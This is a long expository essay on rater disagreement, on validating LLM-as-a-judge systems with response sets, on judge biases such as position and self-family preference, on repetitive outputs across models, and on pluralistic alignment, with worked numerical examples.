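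In the same study, people in cities scored higher overall than people in rural areas. Their lead was larger on questions where annotators agreed strongly, reversed on questions with medium agreement and disappeared where agreement was low. A researcher who looked only at the questions with medium agreement would conclude that rural people were better informed. But the questions differ between the three levels of agreement, so their subject matter may explain the reversal.

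### Disagreement in which nobody is wrong

Some disagreements may remain after everyone has corrected their mistakes and understood the question in the same way. The philosopher Max Kölbel defines faultless disagreement as a case in which one person believes a claim, another believes it is false, and neither has made a mistake. The usual examples are about taste, as when Anna thinks liquorice is tasty and Ben thinks it is not.

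A short argument suggests that either Anna or Ben must be mistaken about whether liquorice is tasty. Either it is tasty or it isn't. If it is, Ben believes something false, and if it isn't, Anna does. Believing something false is a mistake. Kölbel answers that claims about taste are true or false only relative to a perspective, and that people are at fault only if they believe something that is false from their own perspective. Anna's belief is true from her perspective and Ben's is true from his, so neither is at fault.

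John MacFarlane develops a related view in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), where the truth of a claim about taste depends on the tastes of whoever is assessing it. Anna and Ben's claims are therefore each false when the other person assesses them, which explains why the two contradict each other instead of just reporting different preferences. MacFarlane is wary of the word "faultless", because no single assessor can regard both claims as accurate. But Anna and Ben can both follow the rule to assert only what is true by their own tastes.

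Critics doubt that two people can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose Anna says liquorice is tasty and Ben denies it. Isidora Stojanovic argues that if they have different standards in mind, both can be right but they do not really disagree, and if they have the same standard in mind, one of them is wrong. Paul Boghossian objects that Anna can't sincerely believe that liquorice is tasty and also think Ben is not mistaken in denying it. Charles Stevenson had earlier argued that people can disagree in attitude as well as in belief. Two friends who want to eat at different restaurants disagree in attitude, though neither has said anything false.

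Stevenson's account is enough for most evaluations. An evaluator can record that readers prefer different poems without deciding whether truth is relative.

The poem about time fits faultless disagreement best, but the disagreement is between readers who judge the poems. Two different poems do not contradict each other, and neither do the answers "Mexico" and "Peru". When people disagree about the divisors of 196, at least one of them is mistaken. People who disagree about whether "I hate boomers" is hate speech may define hate speech differently, which is Stojanovic's first case. If they agree on a definition but disagree about whether it ought to cover generations, their disagreement is moral, and many people would say that one side of a moral disagreement is wrong.

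Two doctors who give a patient different advice may both be reasonable, given what they know. Being reasonable in this sense is less than Kölbel's definition requires, because one treatment may still work better. Philosophers usually see those who disagree with them about death in the same way, as reasonable but mistaken. Chalmers argues that philosophers keep disagreeing because opponents can usually deny a premise, which is compatible with there being a right answer that nobody can prove.

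### Four tests

An evaluator who does not know why raters disagree can change one thing at a time and see what happens.

| Test | If raters change their answers or agree more | If the disagreement remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same people again later | They were careless or undecided | They have stable views or make stable mistakes |
| Add context | Information was missing | That information was not the cause |
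| Let raters exchange reasons | Someone had missed something, or gave in to pressure | They weigh the reasons differently, or nobody can prove the answer |
| Clarify the instruction | They had understood the task differently | They differ about the matter itself, or the instruction is still unclear |

The easiest way to test whether people are undecided or firmly disagree is to ask them again. Suppose a panel of ten splits 6 to 4 on whether "I hate boomers" is hateful. If all ten are undecided, and each has a 60% chance of choosing "hateful" every time, a person will give the same answer twice 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If all ten hold firm views, nearly everyone will repeat their answer. A repeat rate of 75%, which is about what Xu and Jurgens report for four language tasks, would suggest a mixture of indecision and firm disagreement. The delay between the two rounds has to be long enough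 for people to forget their first answer, or they will seem more certain than they are.

Adding context fixed the physics question about energy. For the patient's question, the evaluator could add the patient's age and how long the symptoms have lasted. If the doctors then agree, the model should learn to ask for those facts. If they disagree more, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's raters did with longer texts, the original wording may have led them all to make the same default assumption.

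When raters exchange reasons, the evaluator should look at what changed their minds. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had good reason to change their verdict when one of them produced an old paper, because the others could read it. If raters only drift towards the majority, they may be giving in, so the evaluator should ask why anyone changed their answer. Continued disagreement is weaker evidence about whether there is a right answer, because some right answers are hard to demonstrate to other people.

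Clearer instructions can greatly reduce disagreement. Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines raised average agreement about hateful posts from 74% to 94%. This shows that people can apply the same rule, but not that the rule is right or that they believe it. To check whether they believe it, an evaluator can ask each annotator for two labels, one for what the rule implies and one for what the annotator personally thinks. If everyone agrees on the first label but splits on the second, people still disagree about what is hateful even though they apply the rule the same way.

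Some disagreements will remain after all four tests. Philosophers who disagree about death and readers who disagree about a poem could keep their answers a year later, with full context, after a long discussion and under clear instructions. This would show that their differences are real, but not whether one side is right. In either case, the evaluator would have no good reason to mark a well-argued answer wrong just because of the side it took.

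## Testing an automated judge when several ratings are defensible

An LLM judge can also give a reasonable rating that most people would not choose. The usual test counts that rating as a mistake, which can make a good judge look worse than a bad one.

### The usual test

Before evaluators let a judge grade thousands of answers, they normally have it rate a small sample that people have already rated. They then count how often its ratings match the gold labels, which are usually the majority's ratings. If the match rate is high enough, they use the judge instead of people. This works well for replies to the question about 196, which are either right or wrong.

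On less clear-cut tasks, the match rate can be misleading. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where people compared pairs of chatbot answers, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human verdict 84.8% of the time, but its kappa was 0.49. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. If people had chosen "A", "B" and "tie" equally often, 84.8% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.77. Ties probably account for much of the gap, because the 84.8% leaves out comparisons in which people found neither answer clearly better, while kappa apparently includes them.

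### Forced choices and response sets

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) object to how the test collects human ratings. Raters usually have to pick one rating for each item, even if they consider two reasonable. Two ratings can seem reasonable because the item lacks context, because the instructions define a property such as "toxic" too loosely, or because people disagree on principle. Guerdan and colleagues propose instead asking each rater for a response set, which contains every rating the rater considers reasonable.

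Suppose a chatbot writes "I hate boomers" in a story, and 100 people rate whether the sentence is hateful. Thirty consider only "yes" reasonable and 20 consider only "no" reasonable. The other 50 would accept either, since the instructions don't specify whether a generation can be a target of hate. When they have to choose, 40 of those 50 pick "no", perhaps because they prefer not to accuse anyone when in doubt. So "no" wins by 60 (20 + 40) to 40 (30 + 10), even though 80 people accept "yes" and only 70 accept "no".

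A judge that answers "yes" gets no credit for this item, although more people accept "yes" than accept the gold label, "no". If the sample has many such items, the evaluator will prefer a judge that shares the raters' habit of picking "no" when in doubt. A soft label doesn't solve the problem, because a split of 40% "yes" to 60% "no" still makes "no" look like the better rating.

The evaluator also can't use the split to infer which answers each rater considered reasonable. If 40 people accepted only "yes" and 60 accepted only "no", the forced choices would be the same. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters never make mistakes, forced choices reveal the response sets only when the task is fully specified, meaning every possible response set has its own option. A yes-or-no question needs one more option, "maybe", and an instruction to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.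 The 100 raters would then split into 30, 20 and 50.

### From a person's view to a recorded rating

Guerdan and colleagues also model how a person arrives at a recorded rating:

1. The person has a stable response set, the ratings that they would consistently endorse if they worked carefully. Differences between people's stable sets are real differences in how they interpret the item.
2. The person may report a different set through inattention, which is rater error.
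3. If the person has to choose, they pick one rating from the set they reported.

As a formula, this is

O = F E θ

Here θ lists the share of people with each stable set, E gives the probability that an error turns one set into another, and F gives the probability of picking each rating from each set. O is the resulting split of forced choices. If nobody makes an error, the share choosing "yes" in the example is

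1 × 0.30 + 0 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.40

Now suppose that 5 of the 50 people who would accept either rating carelessly report only "no". The share choosing "yes" falls from 0.40 to 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.39. The forced choice has a much larger effect here. Even without carelessness, 80% of people accept "yes" but only 40% choose it when they must pick one rating.

Repeating the question won't expose the effect of a forced choice, because a careful person who would accept either rating may pick "no" both times. The model assumes that everyone with the same response set picks from it in the same way. That may be false if, for instance, older people who would accept either rating tend to pick "yes" and younger ones tend to pick "no".

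### How the measure can reverse the result

In this example, two judges each rate the sentence about boomers ten times. Judge A accepts both "yes" and "no" eight times and only "yes" twice. When it has to choose one rating, it always picks "yes". Judge B accepts only "no" all ten times. The table shows results for one measure from each of the four families that Guerdan and colleagues compare.

| Measure | What it compares | Judge A | Judge B | Better judge |
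|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Most common forced choices | 0 | 1 | B |
| Squared error on forced choices | Shares choosing each rating | 0.72 | 0.32 | B |
| Coverage | The judge's choice with all ratings that most people accept | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Squared error on response sets | Shares accepting each rating | 0.05 | 0.73 | A |

For the last row, 80% of people accept "yes" and 70% accept "no". Judge A accepts "yes" 100% of the time and "no" 80% of the time, so its error is (1.0 − 0.8)² + (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.05. Judge B's error is (0 − 0.8)² + (1.0 − 0.7)² = 0.73.

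If the raters had instead been 40 people who accepted only "yes" and 60 who accepted only "no", the errors in the last row would be 0.40 for Judge A and 0.32 for Judge B, making Judge B slightly better. People's forced choices are the same in both cases, so an evaluator who has only those choices can't tell which judge to use.

### How much worse the chosen judge can be

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, which covered properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They looked at two practical uses. In content filtering, a good judge blocks the same outputs as people would. In prevalence estimation, a good judge correctly estimates the share of outputs with a property such as toxicity. They used each measure of agreement to choose a judge, then checked how well that judge did at these uses.

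The judge chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets. An early version of the paper, which covered five models and only toxicity, reported 34%. In one comparison from Guerdan's guide to the study's code, o3-mini was the best judge but ranked fourth based on forced choices.

Even measures that compare whole distributions of forced choices could pick the wrong judge. In an example from Guerdan and colleagues, an earlier set of eight models rated how fluent summaries were. One of these measures selected GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose estimate of the share of fluent summaries was off by 28 percentage points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

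The main weakness of the experiments is that the researchers simulated the human response sets from datasets containing only forced choices. They varied the probability that someone who picked the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. In the example about boomers, this probability is 40/60, or 0.67. It is unknown for people, so the researchers used the range they found in the judges, which was 0.10 to 0.53 for fluency. When they assumed a probability below about 0.2 to 0.3 for people, the best soft-label measure did nearly as well as response sets. The 31% is therefore a worst case, and nobody yet knows how often real raters come close to it.

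In the simulations, 100 items with both a forced choice and a response set were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets. On simple questions, response sets may save raters time because they don't have to decide between close options. Questions with many options will probably take longer.

Evaluators who use response sets still have to choose a threshold for acting on them. If a filter blocks any sentence for which more than half of raters accept "hateful" as a reasonable rating, it will block "I hate boomers", even though 70% also accept "not hateful". A school forum and a site for adult fiction could reasonably set different thresholds. The method also requires a fixed list of ratings, so it doesn't cover judges that give scores on a continuous scale.

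### Position and length

Some of a judge's faults have nothing to do with indeterminacy. Many judges, for example, favour an answer because of where it appears. To measure this, Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and counted how often the first answer won. An unbiased judge would choose it 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4, GPT-5.4 by 8.3 and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. The researchers turned off the step-by-step reasoning that some of these models normally do, so the models might do better in ordinary use.

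The size and direction of position bias also depend on the task. GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, it favoured the second in 83% of the comparisons where order affected its verdict. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figure was 87%, although Norman and colleagues had found a bias of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench. Evaluators therefore can't rely on someone else's measurement of the bias.

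Swapping the order of the two answers helps identify unreliable verdicts. Four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) agreed with the reference answer on 60–69% of pairs when their verdict stayed the same after the swap, but on only 47–51% when it changed, which is no better than chance.

Length seems to be a smaller problem. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and a judge's verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the longer answer won 53.7% of 149,290 comparisons. Neither figure controls for quality, so a judge could still favour length if the longer answers were worse. Norman and colleagues used only one set of instructions, and warn against assuming the result holds for others.

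### Preference for related models

A judge may rate answers from its own model family highly because it is biased or because the answers are good. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by comparing how different judges assess the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support on average, while judges from other families gave them 54.4%, so the Qwen judge's bias was 7.6 percentage points. Comparing its support for Qwen's answers with its support for other models' answers would have given 16 points, but much of that gap reflects the quality of Qwen's answers.

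Judges from all four model families in the study favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. These were older open-weight models with much worse position bias. Changing the order of the answers changed 55.4% of their verdicts. Randomness alone can't explain that rate, because if a judge picks an answer with probability *p* each time, regardless of order, two verdicts will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds 50%.

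The judges could predict text from models in their own family more easily, which may partly explain why they preferred it. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for how predictable the text was, the estimated preference shrank by 61%.

Other studies have had mixed results. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge was slightly harsher on its own family than other judges were. Hiding the models' names does little to reduce the bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own answers to medical questions when the names were hidden, and that showing the names slightly reduced the bias. Removing the rubric did not reduce it.

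### Changing verdicts

Evaluators often set a judge's temperature to zero, which should make it choose the most probable output every time. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at this setting and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once.

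Most of this variation averages out over hundreds of items. Gemini picked the same top models in all ten runs, although two Claude Sonnet judges changed their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs. Replacing the judge made a larger difference. On one benchmark, Gemini and the Sonnet judges ranked 18–29% of model pairs in opposite orders.

Scores for single answers are less stable, especially at higher temperatures. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges score each answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The scores matched the judge's own most frequent score only about 40–80% of the time. They also bunched near the top of the scale, so good and bad answers often tied. One remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If a judge gives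 8 a probability of 60% and 9 a probability of 40%, the answer gets 8.4.

A judge that gives the same ratings every time can still be bad. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability in Norman and colleagues' study, at 0.992, but it also had the worst position bias, consistently favouring the same position.

An unstable judge is not always making mistakes. If both ratings of "I hate boomers" are reasonable, a judge that alternates between them may be responding to real indeterminacy. The evaluator can check by asking the judge for its response set, which is every rating it considers reasonable. If the set includes both ratings every time, the judge's forced choices vary because it accepts either one.

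### A test for one open-ended item

Suppose a patient has had a dull stomach ache since yesterday and asks what to do. An evaluator has replies from several models and wants to know whether an LLM judge can rate them. The evaluator could test this as follows.

1. State the standard. The raters might answer "Could a competent doctor send this reply to an otherwise healthy adult?", with an instruction to tick both "yes" and "no" if doctors could reasonably differ. Whether a visit is worth its price needs a separate question.

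2. Choose qualified raters. Doctors should judge the medical advice, while people who have had to decide whether to pay for a visit can judge how well the reply deals with the cost. If 80% of a panel accept a reply, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points with 20 raters and 35 with five. Five doctors are therefore too few to distinguish broad acceptance from an even split.

3. Collect acceptable sets and reasons. Each doctor works alone, ticks every reasonable rating and writes a sentence in support of each. The reasons show whether doctors who reject a reply object to the same thing, and reveal some misreadings. The doctors should rate a few replies again some weeks later, to show how often they make errors.

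4. Mark what no good answer may do. Recommending a dangerous dose is an obvious example, and so is telling the patient to ignore signs of an emergency. If the doctors disagree about whether a fault disqualifies a reply, it belongs in the ordinary ratings. The evaluator then writes some otherwise excellent replies that each contain one disqualifying fault.

5. Test the judge. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends checking a judge's consistency across different wordings of its instructions before comparing it with people. The evaluator should also run each wording at least five times, the minimum that Ayyagari suggests, and swap the order if the judge compares pairs. Next come the replies with planted faults, and then the comparison with the doctors' response sets. Ideally, the judge's family produced none of the replies.

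6. Report the spread. The report should give the share of doctors who accept each rating, their main reasons, and how much the judge varied.

The planted faults are essential because a judge that reliably recognises good answers can still miss most bad ones. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong had 14 models judge feedback on faulty Python programs written by school pupils. The judges accepted over 96% of correct feedback but caught less than 25% of incorrect feedback. A judge with rates of 96% and 25% would still be right about 89% of the time on a sample of 90 good answers and 10 bad ones.

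With 20 doctors and five runs of the judge, invented results for three replies might look like this:

| Reply | Doctors who accept "yes" | Doctors who accept "no" | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait a day, but get help if certain signs appear | 17 | 9 | Both, in all five runs |
| See a doctor today | 15 | 12 | Only "no" in four runs, both in one |
| Take a dose that is dangerous | 0 | 20 | Only "yes" in two runs, only "no" in three |

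The first two replies give opposite advice, and most doctors would accept either. The judge rates the advice to wait appropriately but rates the advice to see a doctor today too low. Approving the dangerous dose in two of five runs is much more serious, and the evaluator should not let good agreement on the other replies offset this error. Separately checking every dose against a reference work might fix it. The evaluator would then have to run the test again with planted faults that are new to the judge.

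## Whether a model should give one answer, many answers or the reasons that separate them

In the invented test of replies about a stomach ache, most doctors accepted the advice to wait a day, and most also accepted the advice to see a doctor the same day. The model could give the patient one piece of advice, give both, or explain what would make one better than the other.

Most evaluations judge a model by a single answer to each prompt. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) looked at 67 benchmark papers from two conferences and found that more than 90% did this. On such a benchmark, a model can get full marks by giving everyone the same defensible answer. If a million people ask it whether to fear death, they may all hear one view and never learn that there are others.

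### How much models repeat themselves

NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts that people would answer in different ways, most of them from real conversations with ChatGPT. Twenty models answered each prompt ten times. A classifier then grouped answers so similar that a user who had seen one would gain nothing from another. On average, GPT-4o gave 2.9 different answers out of ten and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times it was asked for the best car to get in 2023, while eight of the researchers each named a different car.

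The benchmark also combines variety and quality into one score. If a user sees *k* answers, the score is

U = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ nᵢ uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the quality of answer *i* from 1 to 10, nᵢ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one, and *p* is the chance that the user asks for another, which the researchers set at 0.8. A model that gives the same answer of quality 8 three times scores 8 / 2.44, or about 3.3, while one that gives three different answers of quality 5 scores 5.0. This scoring suits someone looking for a horse's name, but a patient needs one good piece of advice more than three mediocre ones.

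Variety can also come from poor answers. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave an average of 6.7 different answers out of ten, but its combined score was lower than GPT-4o's (2.8 against 3.3).

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) also studied repetition between models. They classed about three-quarters of a set of short English queries from real chatbot users as open-ended (26,070) and the rest as having one valid answer (8,817). They then had more than 70 models answer 100 of the open-ended queries 50 times each, and measured the similarity of the answers by comparing their embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning). Similarity is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

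For the 25 models reported in detail, a model's answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote word-for-word the same motto for a self-help page.

### Are people more varied?

Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". They reported two groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 mostly newer models and had Claude Fable 5 label each metaphor. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, a river appeared in 90.2% and a weaver in 3.3%. So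 there was no large second group, but the river was even more dominant than the original description implied.

The critics' more important objection is that the baseline for similarity was too low. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, which is only about 0.11, and any two sensible answers to the same prompt will score higher than that. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs were above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs were above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Models therefore do repeat ideas, but the raw scores exaggerate how much.

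Neither study shows that people would give more varied answers than models. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and people might use it as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but abandoned a small pilot because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared answers from 23 open-weight models in 13 languages with volunteers' answers to the same prompts. The volunteers' answers came from an existing dataset, which usually had about three per prompt.

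| Answers compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model, asked again | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's. Cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap between one model and different people. The researchers report no such check for different models, so similarities in length and formatting may explain part of that smaller gap.

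*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids embeddings by asking for one word. The study put 96 prompts such as "Name a tree" to 105 models, including recent ones like GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, usually eight times each. When asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. In an older survey, 31% of American students named it first. When the models could pick any word, 46% of their answers were "serendipity".

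For the 20 categories with comparable human data, the most common answer made up, on average, 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. The models were more uniform in 18 of the 20 categories. One exception was countries, where two-thirds of the students named the United States, but the models named it only twice in 820 answers. The students had a slightly different task, listing as many examples as they could, and they were a narrow group. A broader sample of people would probably be more varied, so this is good evidence that models repeat each other more than people do, at least in short answers.

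### Why asking for variety only partly works

As Jain and colleagues argue, sameness is a fault only in some tasks. Where it is, changing the training data may not be enough to fix it. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) took a model that had only learned to predict text and used about a thousand examples to teach it to follow instructions. One example compared time to a sandwich. When the researchers then asked for a metaphor about time, the model still compared it to a river in 48% of its answers, more often than to anything else. The sandwich became a common answer only after they had repeated the example five to seven times. They conclude that a model's tendency to favour certain answers comes from the text it first learns from, and that later training brings this tendency out.

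Automated judges may add to the problem. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of hundreds of answers, and found that judges and reward models matched the average human rating less closely when answers were about equally good or when people disagreed about them. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since any two sets of ratings correlate less when the answers differ less in quality. But if a judge scores one of two equally good answers higher, training on its scores will favour that answer.

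Users can get more variety by asking for it. In NoveltyBench, three leading models of the time roughly matched the variety of eight human writers when researchers showed the models their earlier answers and asked for a different one. Schaeffer and colleagues got less variety from a single prompt telling models to write as a poet who avoids clichés. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Asking for something unusual can also just replace one common answer with another. When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for an unusual fruit, 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan.

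To ask for another answer, a user has to know that one is worth asking for. Someone who wants another suggestion for a horse's name can easily ask, but someone who is told that fearing death isn't useful may take that to be the whole answer.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) proposes three ways for a model to reflect more than one view. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable. A steerable model faithfully takes whichever perspective someone asks for. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a particular population does.

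| Kind | "Should we fear death?" | What an evaluator can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | One reply explains that death takes away good experiences, that it cannot harm someone who no longer exists, and so on | The share of reasonable answers that the reply includes |
| Steerable | Asked to answer as a follower of Epicurus, the model says that death is nothing to us because we are not there to experience it | Whether people who know the perspective recognise it |
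| Distributional | If half of a population says yes, the model says yes half the time | The distance between the model's answers and a survey |

To score Overton pluralism, an evaluator first needs a list of the reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues call this set W(x) for a question *x*, and require a model's output to contain everything in it and nothing else. If a panel lists five positions on death and a reply gives four of them plus an unreasonable one, the reply covers 80% of the list, and 80% of its positions are on the list. An evaluator who reported only coverage would reward a model for listing every opinion it could generate.

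Distributional pluralism is easier to score when a survey exists. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names OpinionsQA and GlobalOpinionsQA as two widely used benchmarks made from surveys. Suppose 50% of a population thinks we should fear death, 30% thinks we should not and 20% is undecided. If a model always says no, the differences between its answer shares and the population's add up to 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.4, out of a possible 2. A model that chose its answers at random with the same probabilities as the population would get a perfect score of 0, even if it could not defend any of them.

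Parikh's comparison with students is in effect a simple distributional test, and as a group the models did badly. Steering also has problems. Ye and colleagues cite research in which models gave similar answers even when told to take different views, and portrayed those views inaccurately.

Developers have tried several designs for Overton pluralism. One, called Modular Pluralism, combines a general model with smaller models trained on text from particular communities, and uses another model to merge their views into one reply. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give pluralistic replies. In both designs, someone has to decide which views belong in the reply.

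### Who decides what is reasonable

An opinion can be socially acceptable without being reasonable, and vice versa. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis showed that far fewer women died after childbirth when doctors washed their hands in a chlorine solution, but many doctors rejected the idea. An Overton-pluralistic model could have left out hand-washing then and still matched respectable opinion. If the Overton window is instead defined as the answers that good reasons support, whoever defines it has to judge those reasons, which is the hard part of the original question.

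Distributional pluralism, which counts opinions, has the same problems as soft labels. Somebody has to choose whose opinions to include, and a model that matches those opinions also copies the mistaken ones.

Defenders of pluralism can reply that giving a single answer also requires these choices. A developer whose model tells everyone that fearing death isn't useful has also decided which view is reasonable, and has hidden the alternatives. With an explicit list, outsiders can at least see what is missing and object. I think this reply refutes the claim that a single answer is neutral, but it doesn't help the developer decide what to put on the list.

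### False balance

A model gives a false balance when it presents two positions as equally well supported and they are not. If a patient's symptoms suggest a heart attack, a reply that gives equal space to calling an ambulance and resting overnight is dangerous, even though some people might do either.

In theory, Overton pluralism excludes this case, because resting at home is not a reasonable answer to a heart attack. But the definition covers only which answers to include, not how much support each has. A reply can meet it and still mislead by giving equal space to a view held by nearly every expert and one that is barely defensible. An evaluator could test for this by asking readers of the reply how strong they think the evidence for each position is, and comparing their estimates with experts'.

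Political requests are harder, because people also disagree about which positions deserve equal treatment. CoVal, an OpenAI dataset of public input on how models should behave, supplies four sample answers to each request. The requests include polishing an essay that calls European colonisation a blessing for indigenous people, saying whether homosexuality is a sin, and explaining why skin-whitening products are popular in some Asian countries. Annotators can rank the four answers, but a ranking doesn't record why someone prefers one. A person who ranks a refusal to polish the essay first may think the essay is inaccurate or that a model should stay out of politics altogether, and these two reasons lead to different rules for the next request.

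An evaluator could also swap the political side of a request and compare how much help the model gives. If the model polishes an essay for a tax rise but lectures the author of an essay against one, it is probably biased. This test works less well for the essay on colonisation, since the opposite essay may be more accurate. Equal help is a good standard where both sides have a reasonable case, so the evaluator must first judge whether they do.

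### Positions without reasons

Ye's essay makes a different complaint, that models which only produce a mix of views risk "bothsidesism", in which people get many opinions without the commitments that led anyone to hold them. Suppose someone asks a therapist whether to leave their partner, and after thinking for a long time the therapist says that they could leave or they could stay. This covers every option but doesn't help, because the person needs reasons for choosing between them.

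Ye helped write the roadmap to pluralistic alignment and still supports its aim, but objects to the most basic form of pluralism, which covers the range of outputs without judging them. The definition of Overton pluralism allows a model to give reasons, but a score based on coverage doesn't count them. A reply that names five positions on death in five sentences would score higher than one that explains three of them well.

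Reasons also help people use an answer they did not ask for. Epicurus thought death was nothing to us, and his argument depends on the claim that only experiences can harm us. A reader who knows this can test that claim instead of only agreeing or disagreeing with the conclusion, for instance by thinking of someone who never finds out that their friends betrayed them.

### Answers as branching decisions

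Ye and colleagues built the conceptual multiverse to show people which choices separate one answer from another. The idea comes from statistics. Researchers who test whether a drug works may have to decide whether to drop unusual results and whether to adjust for age. These two choices give four defensible analyses. In a multiverse analysis, the researchers run all four and report how the result changes. If the drug appears to work only when they drop the unusual results, readers can see that the conclusion depends on that choice.

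Someone answering "Should we fear death?" might first decide how to approach the question. They could ask whether death takes something valuable from us. They might then decide that we lose all the experiences we would otherwise have had, and conclude that we should fear death. Or they could start from what it is like to live knowing that we will die, and might conclude that death gives life its urgency and that people who fear it misunderstand it.

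Each option corresponds to a step, an instruction to the system on how to develop the reasoning. Users see only the questions and options. They can work forwards by choosing options, or pick an answer they like and trace it back to the decisions that produced it.

The system builds a multiverse in a loop. One agent generates the whole tree as a computer program, a second agent runs six checks on it, and a third repairs any parts that fail.

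| Check | A decision fails if… |
|---|---|
| Unambiguity | a step could reasonably lead somewhere quite different |
| Faithfulness | a step does something other than what its option says |
| Distinctness | the checker cannot tell which step belongs to which option |
| Consistency | an option contradicts an earlier choice |
| Completeness | a reasonable option is missing |
| Question continuity | a different question would follow more naturally |

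Repairs can cause new failures. If the repair agent makes a vague step more precise, the step may commit the user to more than its option says. The finished trees average 60 decisions and 140 answers in philosophy, and 464 decisions and 632 answers in poetry.

The researchers adapted the system to each field with the help of one expert: a philosophy professor, an AI alignment researcher and a poet. Each expert talked through how to reason well in their field, and the team turned this into written principles and a worked example. The poetry version starts with a concrete image, such as a particular person's hands for a poem about hands, and leaves the choice of form until later. The alignment version starts with the question of what the person making a request wants to achieve.

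All three agents and the checker used Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a view that the model tends to omit could be missing from the tree and still pass the completeness check. The experts' guidance reduces this risk, but the findings on repetition are a good reason to have a different model, or a person, look for missing options.

### What fifteen people did with it

Ye and colleagues tested the system with 15 students, five each in philosophy, poetry and alignment. The philosophy students wrote an essay after talking to ChatGPT and revised it after exploring a multiverse. The poetry students gathered material for a poem, first from ChatGPT and then from a multiverse. The alignment students ranked the four CoVal answers to a contested request and described the ideal answer, then did both again after marking paths through a multiverse as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable.

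| Field | Result after using the multiverse |
|---|---|
| Philosophy | One student reversed their answer, two changed a definition or conclusion, one restructured the essay and one added open questions |
| AI alignment | Two changed their ideal answer, two kept a refusal but added a reason or an offer of help, and one added three factors to consider |
| Poetry | Four said they had learned something about poetry and one had not; none had learned anything from ChatGPT |

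The student who reversed their answer had argued that being identical differs from being indistinguishable, using the example of two blocks of computer memory with the same contents in different places. After using the multiverse, the student decided that location is an observable property, so the example supported the opposite view. A list of positions would be less likely to prompt this kind of revision, because the student had to see what the argument depended on.

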